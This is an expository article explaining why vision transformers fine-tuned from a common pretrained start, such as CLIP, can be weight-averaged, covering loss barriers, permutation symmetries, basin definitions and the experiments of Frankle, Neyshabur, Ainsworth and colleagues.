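# Low-Loss Basins in Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers: Why Independently Fine-Tuned Models Can Be Averaged

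## Background: fine-tuning, loss surfaces and averaging weights

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks into one by setting each weight to the mean of its values across those networks. Averaging two networks trained independently from scratch usually produces a useless model. But when vision transformers are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, their average often classifies images at least as well as the best of them. The usual explanation is that these models all lie in one low-loss basin, a region in the space of possible weights where every model performs well.

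### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes images with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), changing the original transformer as little as possible.

The network first cuts an image into square patches. An image of H × W pixels gives HW/P² patches of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 49 patches when P = 32 and 196 when P = 16. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of length D. The network adds a learned position vector to each patch vector to record where the patch was in the image, and puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

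The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, self-attention, mixes information between patches. Learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each vector, and how closely one patch's query matches another's key determines how much of the second patch's value goes into the first patch's updated vector. Several of these mechanisms, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each vector separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and a second matrix brings the result back to length D. After the last layer, a classification head turns the class token's vector into one score per class.

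ViT-Base, the smallest version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of length 768, and 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward part. It has 86 million weights in total. ViT-Large has 24 layers and 307 million weights. In a name such as ViT-B/32, the letter gives the size and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and CLIP

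Vision transformers need a lot of training data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base when both were first trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The full benefit of the larger model appeared only with an in-house Google collection of 303 million images. Few people can repeat training on that scale, so training usually has two stages. Pretraining is the long first run on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for the task at hand, with a new classification head replacing the old one.

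Most experiments on averaging vision transformers start from OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each output a vector. In every batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, and lowers the similarity of all the mismatched pairings.

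A model trained this way can classify images with no further training. The text encoder converts a phrase containing each class name, such as "a photo of a dog", into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. It was much weaker on satellite photographs, German traffic signs and counting objects, which left plenty of room for fine-tuning to improve it.

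Radford and colleagues trained three vision transformers as image encoders for CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14), and these remain the standard test bed for model merging. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests its merging method on three CLIP vision transformers, and *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) also uses CLIP models for its vision experiments.

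To turn CLIP into an ordinary classifier, researchers attach a linear classification head to the image encoder. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) initialized this head either with the class-name vectors from the text encoder or by training the head alone while holding the encoder fixed. They then fine-tuned all the weights together. The runs they averaged shared one set of initial weights, called a *common start* below.

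### The loss surface

Write all the weights of a network as one long list, θ. This is the parameter vector. For ViT-Base it has 86 million entries, so each possible setting of the network is one point in a space of 86 million dimensions. The loss measures how badly the network with those weights does on a set of n labelled images:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

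Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for image x, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss on a single prediction. For classifiers, ℓ is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1, which is the probability each class gets when the network spreads its prediction evenly over ten classes.

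The loss attaches one number to every point of parameter space, and it helps to picture that number as a height above the point. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define the loss landscape in just this way, as the graph of the loss over parameter space. Training is then a walk downhill. At each step the optimizer computes the slope on a small random batch of images and moves the weights against it:

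$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Optimizers used in practice refine this rule. Each batch gives a slightly different slope, so two runs that start at the same point but process the images in a different order follow different routes.

A drawing of the loss surface as hills and valleys has two horizontal directions, while the real surface has millions, so a valley that looks closed in the drawing may have an exit along a direction the drawing omits. The height depends on the data as well as the weights, so "low loss" always means low on a particular dataset. The same parameter vector has one height on the training images, another on test images, and perhaps a very different one on another task.

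### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Suppose fine-tuning has produced k models with parameter vectors θ₁, …, θₖ. An output ensemble runs all of them on the same image and averages what comes out:

$$f_{\text{ensemble}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x;\theta_i)$$

A weight average, or model soup, moves the averaging inside the function:

$$f_{\text{soup}}(x)=f\Big(x;\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Big)$$

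The two formulas look alike, but an ensemble of ten models needs ten times the memory and computation of a single model for every image. The weight average is itself a single model, so it needs the same memory and computation however many models are averaged.

The loss of an ensemble that averages its members' output scores can never exceed the members' mean loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of those scores. Averaging the members' weights has no such guarantee, because the loss is not a convex function of the weights. Each layer's weights multiply the results of the layer before, with nonlinear functions in between. If the output were a linear function of the weights, both methods would give the same output and the guarantee would apply to weight averaging too.

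### Why averaging weights should fail

Averaging weights could fail because the loss surface is non-convex. When the networks were trained separately, we should expect it to fail, because of a symmetry in the way networks store what they have learned.

The smallest example has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

$$f(x)=a_1\,\sigma(w_1x)+a_2\,\sigma(w_2x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Network A has incoming weights w = (1, −1) and outgoing weights a = (1, 1). Its first unit is active for positive inputs and its second for negative ones, and together they compute |x|. Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives network B, which has w = (−1, 1) and a = (1, 1). Network B adds the same two terms in the other order, so it computes the same function, but its weights are a different point in parameter space.

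The mean of the two parameter vectors is w = (0, 0), a = (1, 1), so both hidden units output zero for every input.

| Input x | Network A | Network B | Output ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With |x| as the correct answer and squared error as the loss, A and B both have a loss of 0 on these four inputs, but their weight average has a loss of 2.5. A quarter of the way from A to B, the network outputs half of |x| and the loss is 0.625. The loss therefore rises along the straight line from A to B until the midpoint, then falls back to 0.

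The weights cancel completely because they were chosen to be opposite, but averaging can damage the network without complete cancellation. With incoming weights of 3 and −1, the original network outputs 3x for positive inputs and |x| for negative ones. Averaged with its swapped copy, it outputs 2x for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Averaging a two-unit network with its swapped copy always produces two identical units, which can compute only what a single unit could, and no single unit of this kind can produce |x|.

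The same thing happens in a layer of any width. Let W and b be the weights and offsets going into a hidden layer, let V be the weights coming out of it, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. As Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, set out, the replacement

$$W\to PW,\qquad b\to Pb,\qquad V\to VP^{\top}$$

leaves the network's function unchanged. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, and the outgoing weights then undo it. Ainsworth and colleagues credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who made it in 1990.

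A layer of n units has n! orderings, so a network with d − 1 hidden layers of that width has (n!)^(d−1) equivalent settings of its weights. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) point out in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* that every lowest point of the loss surface therefore has that many copies. For a plain three-layer network 512 units wide, Ainsworth and colleagues put the number at 10^3498. The same arithmetic for ViT-Base, which has 12 feed-forward parts of 3,072 units each, gives more than 10^112,000.

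Transformers have further symmetries. Zhao and colleagues list the order of the attention heads, which is as arbitrary as the order of hidden units. Inside each head, multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix and the key weights by its inverse leaves the attention scores unchanged. There are infinitely many such matrices, so the equivalent weight settings of a transformer form continuous families as well as separate copies.

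Two networks that start from different random weights need not end up with the same arrangement of units, and averaging them blends units that do unrelated jobs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on small six-layer vision transformers trained from scratch with different random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss along the straight line between two models rose as much as 1.69 above the level interpolated between their own losses. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives a loss of 2.30, so a rise of 1.69 undoes most of what training achieved. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rise was 2.46. The rise disappeared when Theus and colleagues first used the symmetries to align one model with the other, so mismatched arrangements accounted for much of it.

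### The puzzle of the common start

Fine-tuned models avoid at least part of this problem because hidden unit 17 in one run starts from the same pretrained unit as hidden unit 17 in every other run. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives this shared ordering as part of the reason fine-tuned models are easier to connect. But a shared ordering removes only one cause of failure. The loss surface is still non-convex, so separate runs could end in different valleys with a ridge between them.

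Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, randomly choosing the learning rate, the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), the number of passes through the data and other settings. They also varied the data augmentation, the random cropping and distortion of training images. Because augmentation changes the images, runs that differ in it have slightly different loss surfaces. No run received any information about the others, so the models could have ended up with very different weights. Yet averages of such models often match or beat the best single run, which Wortsman and colleagues call "perhaps surprising". According to Crisostomi, companies often use the method to produce their best models.

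A shared basin would explain why fine-tuned models can be averaged. In *SoK*, a survey of model merging, Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) describe a basin as a low point of the loss surface together with the locally convex region around it. If all the fine-tuned models lie in one such region, so does their average. The idea is now familiar enough that Lu and colleagues assume it in their theory, which they apply to models fine-tuned on different tasks, where a shared basin is far less obvious.

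A successful average is weak evidence that models share a basin, because it measures the loss at only one point between them, while a basin is a whole region in a space with millions of dimensions. We therefore need to ask whether models fine-tuned from a common start share a basin, and what measurements would show it, given that researchers can inspect only a few lines and slices of the space.

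## What "no loss barrier" and "the same basin" mean

The simplest test of whether two models share a basin is to measure the loss along the straight line between their parameter vectors, A and B. Each point on the line is (1 − λ)A + λB, where λ goes from 0 at A to 1 at B, and λ = ½ gives the weight average. A basin is convex, so a basin that contains both models also contains the whole line between them. If the loss along the line rises far above the losses of A and B, the models do not share a basin, but the absence of such a rise does not prove that they do.

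### Measuring the barrier

The usual formula for the climb comes from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, and more recent work such as *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) still uses it:

$$\text{barrier}(A,B)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big\{L\big((1-\lambda)A+\lambda B\big)-\big[(1-\lambda)L(A)+\lambda L(B)\big]\Big\}$$

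The square bracket is the loss a mixture would have if the loss changed at a constant rate from A to B. The barrier is the most by which the real loss exceeds that value. It is never negative, because the difference is zero at both ends. When it is close to zero, A and B have linear mode connectivity. ("Mode" here means a low point of the loss surface that training has reached.)

Suppose A has a loss of 0.40 and B a loss of 0.60, and a researcher measures five points:

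| λ | Measured loss | Interpolated loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.06, at λ = 0.75. Testing only the weight average would have given 0.02. The mixture at λ = 0.25 does better than the interpolated value but is still worse than A.

Some papers subtract the mean of the two endpoint values instead. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) does this with the error rate, and Khan and colleagues do it with the loss. In the example, this gives 0.61 − 0.50 = 0.11. Most of that comes from the gap between the endpoints, since a loss that rose steadily from 0.40 to 0.60, with no hump, would score 0.10. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) states this formula only for models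 with roughly equal losses, where the two formulas nearly agree. Fine-tuning runs with different settings can end at quite different losses, so the formula of Entezari and colleagues suits them better.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether two models have a barrier between them can depend on the dataset used to measure it. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that shared the early part of their training and then saw the data in different orders. They looked for the earliest point at which the two copies could separate and still end up with no barrier between them. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this point came about 20% of the way through training when they measured error on test images, but later when they used training images. For another network, Inception-v3, copies that separated 16% of the way through had no barrier on test images,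 but a barrier remained on training images at every separation point they tried.

Loss can also change when accuracy doesn't. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on every image, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but every prediction is still right. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found humps in the loss on paths between image classifiers, although accuracy hardly changed. The networks at the humps were overconfident, including when they were wrong. Rescaling their output scores, which doesn't change the predicted classes, lowered and flattened the test loss. A loss barrier also has no upper limit, which makes barriers hard to compare across tasks. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) therefore proposes an accuracy barrier that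 always lies between 0 and 1.

The cutoff for "no barrier" is a convention. Frankle and colleagues use 2 percentage points of error, averaged over nine pairs of networks. This allows for noise, but an individual pair can exceed the cutoff while the average stays below it. The cutoff is also loose for model averaging, because an averaged model with an error rate two points higher than the original models would be of little use.

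The spacing of the points matters because a ridge can fit between two of them, so any such measurement gives only a lower bound on the barrier for the data in question. Frankle and colleagues evaluate 30 points on each line, Kiss and colleagues 25, and Garipov and colleagues 121. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, sample their paths very densely because, they note, nobody can bound how steeply the loss may rise. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traced a path of low-loss points through the loss surface of a network with only 136 weights. Points interpolated between them had much higher loss because the valley was narrow and sharply curved.

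Too few test examples can cause the opposite error, since the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested 11 points per line on 512 examples. At that sample size, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 2-point threshold. They used the same examples at every point on a line, which cancels some of the noise. When they repeated the experiment with 256 examples, their models still fell into the same groups.

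Two networks that compute the same function can have a barrier between them even when their units are in the same order. Take a single hidden unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, which computes a·max(0, wx). The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give x for positive inputs, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), gives about 3x. If the second setting is (1,000, 0.001) instead, the average gives about 250x. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this kind of rescaling can make the barrier between two solutions arbitrarily large. The paper suggests that such extreme barriers do not show up in practice partly because ordinary training may reach only a small part of the set of solutions.

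### Straight lines and curved paths

A barrier on the straight line does not rule out a way round it. Garipov and colleagues looked for detours between networks trained from different random weights. They held the two networks A and B fixed and introduced a third parameter vector, θ, as a movable bend. One kind of path went straight from A to θ and then straight from θ to B. The other was a smooth curve:

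$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2A+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2B,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the slope of the loss there, and moved θ to lower it. After enough steps, the whole path had low loss. The table gives the highest test error along each route for two of their convolutional networks.

| Network and dataset | Endpoints | Straight line | Smooth curve | Path with one bend |
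|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% | 98.8% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give an error of 90%. The smooth curve for VGG-16 was only 1.55 times as long as the straight line.

Draxler and colleagues independently found similar paths using a method from chemistry. They placed a string of points along the straight line between two solutions, moved each point downhill at right angles to the string, and added points wherever the loss between neighbours was too high. They connected ten solutions for each type of network, and these solutions were different classifiers. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, at most 70% of the images that one solution misclassified were also misclassified by another. They concluded that such solutions are better pictured as points on one connected low-loss surface than as the bottoms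 of separate valleys.

A low-loss curved path between two models is poor evidence that they can be averaged, because such paths exist even where averaging fails. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on text classification and found large barriers on the straight line between some pairs of models. They easily found a curved path with nearly constant loss between such models. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern in another language model, T5. They trained small added modules, called adapters, from different random starting weights. Performance fell sharply along the straight line between two solutions but not along a smooth curve. Finding a curve also requires training θ, so the path runs through a newly trained network, whereas weight averaging involves no further training.

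"Barrier" can refer to either kind of path, so readers need to check which kind a theoretical paper uses. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, explicitly makes no claim about linear connectivity.

### A definition of a basin

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, require a basin to be a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Two solutions can therefore be in different basins even if a curved low-loss path connects them. If any low-loss path were enough, nearly all trained networks of a given design would share one basin, and being in the same basin would not explain why models can be averaged.

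Let S be a closed convex set of parameter vectors with n entries each, and let μ be the mean loss of points drawn uniformly from S. Then S is an (ε, δ)-basin if it meets three conditions. Inside S, the loss must be nearly constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim S}\,\big|L(w)-\mu\big|\le\varepsilon$$

Next, the loss must rise around the edge. Draw two random points w₁ and w₂ from S, follow the line from w₁ through w₂, and call the point where it leaves S the exit point f. Add random noise ν, with a typical length of δ, to the exit point. On average, the loss must be at least 2ε above μ:

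$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f+\nu)-\mu\big]\ge 2\varepsilon,\qquad \nu\sim\mathcal{N}\big(0,\tfrac{\delta^2}{n}I\big)$$

The loss must also rise for anyone who carries straight on. Let u be the direction from w₁ to f, scaled to length 1, and continue past f by a random distance |s| of typical size δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f+|s|\,u)-\mu\big]\ge 2\varepsilon,\qquad s\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\delta^2)$$

So ε is the variation allowed inside the basin, and δ is how far outside one has to go before the loss clearly rises.

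A network with a single weight shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the loss is 0.1 when the weight is between −1 and 1 and rises by 1 per unit outside that range, and ε = 0.02. The interval from −1 to 1 is a basin if δ is slightly above 0.1. With that δ, noise at an exit point raises the loss by 0.04 on average (half the time it points back inside, where the loss does not change), and moving farther in the same direction raises it by 0.08. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is just as flat, but it is not a basin for this δ because it is part of a larger flat stretch, so a short step past either end does not change the loss. The interval from −2 to 2 fails because the loss inside it varies by 0.28 on average, far more than ε.

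None of the conditions requires μ to be small. A high plateau surrounded by higher ground would qualify, so the definition of a "low-loss basin" must also require μ to be low. The definition also uses averages over S, so S can contain a few points with high loss, and the weight average of a particular set of models could be one of them. In addition, nobody can draw uniform samples from an unknown region with millions of dimensions. Neyshabur and colleagues estimated ε and δ by extending the line through two fine-tuned models until the error rose, which tests only one line through the supposed basin.

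Juneja and colleagues use "basin" differently. In their ε-convex basin, the loss of any mixture may exceed the corresponding mixture of losses by at most ε:

$$L\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i w_i\Big)\le\varepsilon+\sum_i\alpha_i L(w_i),\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

A steep, perfectly rounded bowl meets Juneja and colleagues' condition with ε = 0, because that condition concerns whether the loss bulges upwards. If the bowl is steep enough, it fails Neyshabur and colleagues' flatness condition, which concerns how much the loss varies. Two papers can therefore mean different things when they report that models share a basin.

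### What tests on pairs of models miss

Qin and colleagues infer that two solutions probably lie in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between them. This inference is reasonable for two models, but testing pairs is a risky way to extend it to a larger group.

Suppose a valley is shaped like the letter L when seen from above, with model A at the top, B at the corner and C at the end of the foot. The straight lines from A to B and from B to C stay on the valley floor, but the straight line from A to C crosses higher ground. For example, let the loss at (x, y) be the smaller of x and y, where both are zero or more. If A is at (0, 1), B at (0, 0) and C at (1, 0), the loss is zero all the way from A to B and from B to C, but it is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), the average of A and C.

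Garipov and colleagues' path with one bend is a real valley of this shape. For VGG-16, the test error never exceeded 7.3% on either straight piece, but it reached 90% on the direct line between the ends. Draxler and colleagues point out that joining a curved path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is no greater than the highest loss on the two original paths. Straight lines do not combine in this way, so showing that a low-loss straight line connects every model in a group to one reference model does not show that such lines connect the models to each other.

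The average of three models can have a higher loss than any of them, even when there is no loss barrier between any pair. For example, three models could sit at the corners of a triangle where the loss is 27αβγ. Here α, β and γ are the models' shares in a mixture, so α + β + γ = 1. Along each edge one share is zero, so the loss is zero and every pair passes the barrier test. At the center, which is the average of all three models, each share is ⅓ and the loss is 1.

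Juneja and colleagues found a milder version of this hill when they mapped the loss on planes through three BERT models. The loss still rose in the middle when the models generalized in similar ways, though less than when they generalized differently. The researchers concluded that low-loss connections between pairs are necessary but not sufficient for all mixtures to have low loss.

The gap grows with the number of models. The 72 models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet form 2,556 pairs, but about 5 × 10²¹ groups of two or more that could be averaged. A better test is to draw random mixtures from the models' convex hull, the set of all mixtures with non-negative shares that add up to one. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021) does this for low-loss regions that join separately trained networks, checking 25 random models from each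 region. A 2022 study by Yunis and colleagues, which forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), found a high-dimensional convex hull of low loss between the endpoints of several training runs. That is much stronger evidence of a shared region than any number of pairwise tests, although random mixtures can still miss a small area of higher loss.

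### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Even for two models, "they are in the same basin" can mean four different things. It can mean that there is no barrier between them, that the loss is convex along the line between them, that both lie in a convex region where the loss is flat, or that their average is better than either of them. Convex along the line means that the loss curve never rises above the straight segment joining any two of its points. The five loss curves below show that some of these claims can hold while others fail, although the "flat" column can test flatness only along the line. Each curve gives the loss at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with straight segments in between.

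| Loss along the line | No barrier | Convex | Flat | Average beats both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.50, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.50, 0.70, 0.40, 0.70, 0.50 | no | no | no | yes |

If the loss curve is convex, there is no barrier, because a convex curve never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, including the endpoints. But a curve with no barrier need not be convex. The fourth curve has a bump in the middle, but the bump stays below the endpoints' loss, so the barrier is zero. Juneja and colleagues' "convexity gap" detects such bumps by taking the largest barrier between any two points on the line. For the fourth curve, the gap is 0.10, between λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.75.

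In a flat region, the loss is convex and has no barrier, up to a small tolerance. If every loss in the region is within ε of some value, no line segment inside it can have a barrier above 2ε. But a loss can be convex and have no barrier without being flat, as with a bowl or a steady slope. And a flat line does not imply a flat region, because the loss might rise steeply in directions away from the line.

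If the average is better than both models, none of the other three claims has to be true. In the last row, for example, the average sits in a dip between two high ridges. None of those three claims guarantees a better average, either. Averaging changes nothing on a perfectly flat surface, so models that gain a lot from averaging cannot be on one.

Kiss and colleagues found a related pattern in real networks. They trained pairs of extra-wide ResNets separately on CIFAR-10 and reordered the units of one network to match the other. Mixing 10% of one network's weights into the other raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain. Accuracy then fell towards the midpoint of the line between the two networks. These networks were not fine-tuned from a common starting point, but a soup with tuned mixing weights could likewise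 be at a good point on a line where accuracy is otherwise poor.

With no barrier, the averaged model's loss is at most the mean of the two models' losses, so the averaged model cannot be worse than the worse of the two. To beat the better model as well, its loss must dip below that mean by more than half the difference between the two models' losses. When A and B are equally good, any dip is enough. When their losses are 0.40 and 0.60, the dip must exceed 0.10. The size of the dip depends on how sharply the loss curves between the models and how far apart they are.

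## What the common start contributes

Models fine-tuned from a common start have two advantages over models trained from separate starts. Their units begin in the same order, and their weights begin at a point that a long training run has reached. Experiments that change the starting point help separate the effects of these two advantages.

### Splitting one training run in two

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained the two copies with different data orders and random augmentation. At k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights. The table gives the rise in error between the finished copies at k = 0. It also gives the earliest split that left no barrier on test images, where they counted a rise under 2 points as no barrier. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

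| Network | Dataset | Error between copies at k = 0 | Barrier gone from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | rises by less than 1 point | k = 0 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | rises to random guessing | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | rises to random guessing | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | rises to random guessing | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | rises to random guessing | epoch 18 (20%) |

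At k = 0, corresponding units in the two copies have the same positions and weights. The finished copies still could not be averaged for any network except LeNet, so identical starting weights are not enough. Random initialization does not determine the role each hidden unit will learn, and the order of the training data can still influence it.

A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which might explain the falling barrier by itself. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving the copies a full-length training run with a restarted learning-rate schedule for every value of k. This did not change the barriers, so they depended on the state of the network at the split. This version is also close to fine-tuning, because each copy starts a new run from weights that are already useful, though it trains on the original dataset.

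### Pretrained weights against random weights

Neyshabur and colleagues tested fine-tuning with a ResNet-50 and four sets of 50,000 training images each. Three sets came from DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in photographs ("real"), clip art and quick sketches ("quickdraw"). The fourth came from CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. On each dataset, they trained some networks from ImageNet-pretrained weights and others from random weights.

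Pairs of fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some mixtures did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, which were only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result at k = 0.

The fine-tuned networks also ended closer together. The table gives the straight-line distances between parameter vectors.

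| Dataset | Between two fine-tuned runs | Between two random-start runs | From a fine-tuned run to the pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Quickdraw | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |

On the real photographs, a fine-tuned network ended 165 from the common start and 193 from the other fine-tuned network. In a space with so many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two runs that moved 165 in unrelated directions would end about 233 apart. The runs therefore moved partly in the same direction. If both moved equally far, the angle between their paths was about 72 degrees on the photographs and 50 degrees on the X-rays.

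Distance alone doesn't explain the barriers. On CheXpert, the random-start networks were separated by a barrier and the fine-tuned networks weren't, even though the random-start networks were only about a quarter farther apart.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the networks' learned features using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. Two fine-tuned CheXpert networks scored 0.67 in the first layer and 0.16 in the last block, while two random-start networks scored 0.002 and 0.04. CKA ignores the order of the units, so two networks with the same features in a different order would score 1. Taken at face value, the low scores mean that the random-start networks had learned different features and that reordering their units could not make them match.

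Networks with a large barrier between them and almost no similarity by CKA can still behave very much alike. On clip art, two random-start networks got the same 5,359 test images wrong, and each made only about 800 mistakes that the other avoided. They shared about 87% of their errors, compared with about 84% for two fine-tuned networks. Neyshabur and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned pair had fewer unshared mistakes, but that pair made far fewer mistakes altogether.

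The next table lists the (ε, δ)-basins that Neyshabur and colleagues estimated along the line through each pair of fine-tuned models, using test error as the loss.

| Dataset | Mean error in the basin | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 21.1% | 0.0038 | 49.14 |
| Clip art | 21.5% | 0.0054 | 98.28 |
| Quickdraw | 32.9% | 0.0034 | 49.14 |

For the real photographs, the error varies by about 0.4 percentage points along the flat stretch. Past the edge, it rises by at least twice that amount within a quarter of the distance between the two models, a step typically of size 49. Both models lie near the edges of the flat stretch, and their average lies well inside it. The random-start pairs did not share a basin for any reasonable ε.

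Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned from weights saved partway through pretraining. Later checkpoints gave higher final accuracy up to epoch 10 on quickdraw and up to about epoch 60 on the real photographs and clip art. They suggest that pretraining enters its final basin at some point, and that any checkpoint after that is good enough to fine-tune from. That would fit Frankle and colleagues' results, but this experiment measured accuracy, not barriers.

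Apart from the small LeNet, all of these networks are convolutional. Transformers have attention heads and a larger set of symmetries, so they need to be tested separately.

### Relabelling separately trained networks

If two separate runs learn much the same units but store them in a different order, reordering one network's units to match the other's should remove the loss barrier between the networks without changing what either computes. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this holds for most solutions that ordinary training finds, if the network is wide enough.

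They could not search all the orderings, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. If separate runs differ only in the order of their units, the barriers between them should look like the barriers between randomly shuffled copies of a single trained network. The two kinds of barrier were similar across more than 3,000 trained networks, but this is weak support for deep networks. Between separately trained VGG-16s and ResNet-18s, the training error rose by 84 to 99 percentage points, which is close to the maximum. Barriers that high would be similar whether or not the conjecture was true.

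Ainsworth and colleagues searched for the orderings directly. Their fastest method, weight matching, looks for the reordering π of network B that brings it closest to network A:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2$$

The order chosen for the units in one layer affects the best order for the next, and no fast algorithm can solve the whole problem exactly unless P = NP. Weight matching therefore reorders one layer at a time and holds the others fixed. Pairing the units of a single layer is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, which a computer can solve exactly. The method cycles through the layers until the pairings stop changing, which takes seconds to minutes and requires no images. A second method pairs units that respond to the same training images. A third, much slower method adjusts the ordering to lower the loss of the averaged network.

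All three matching methods removed the barrier between small networks trained on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between ResNet-20s only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

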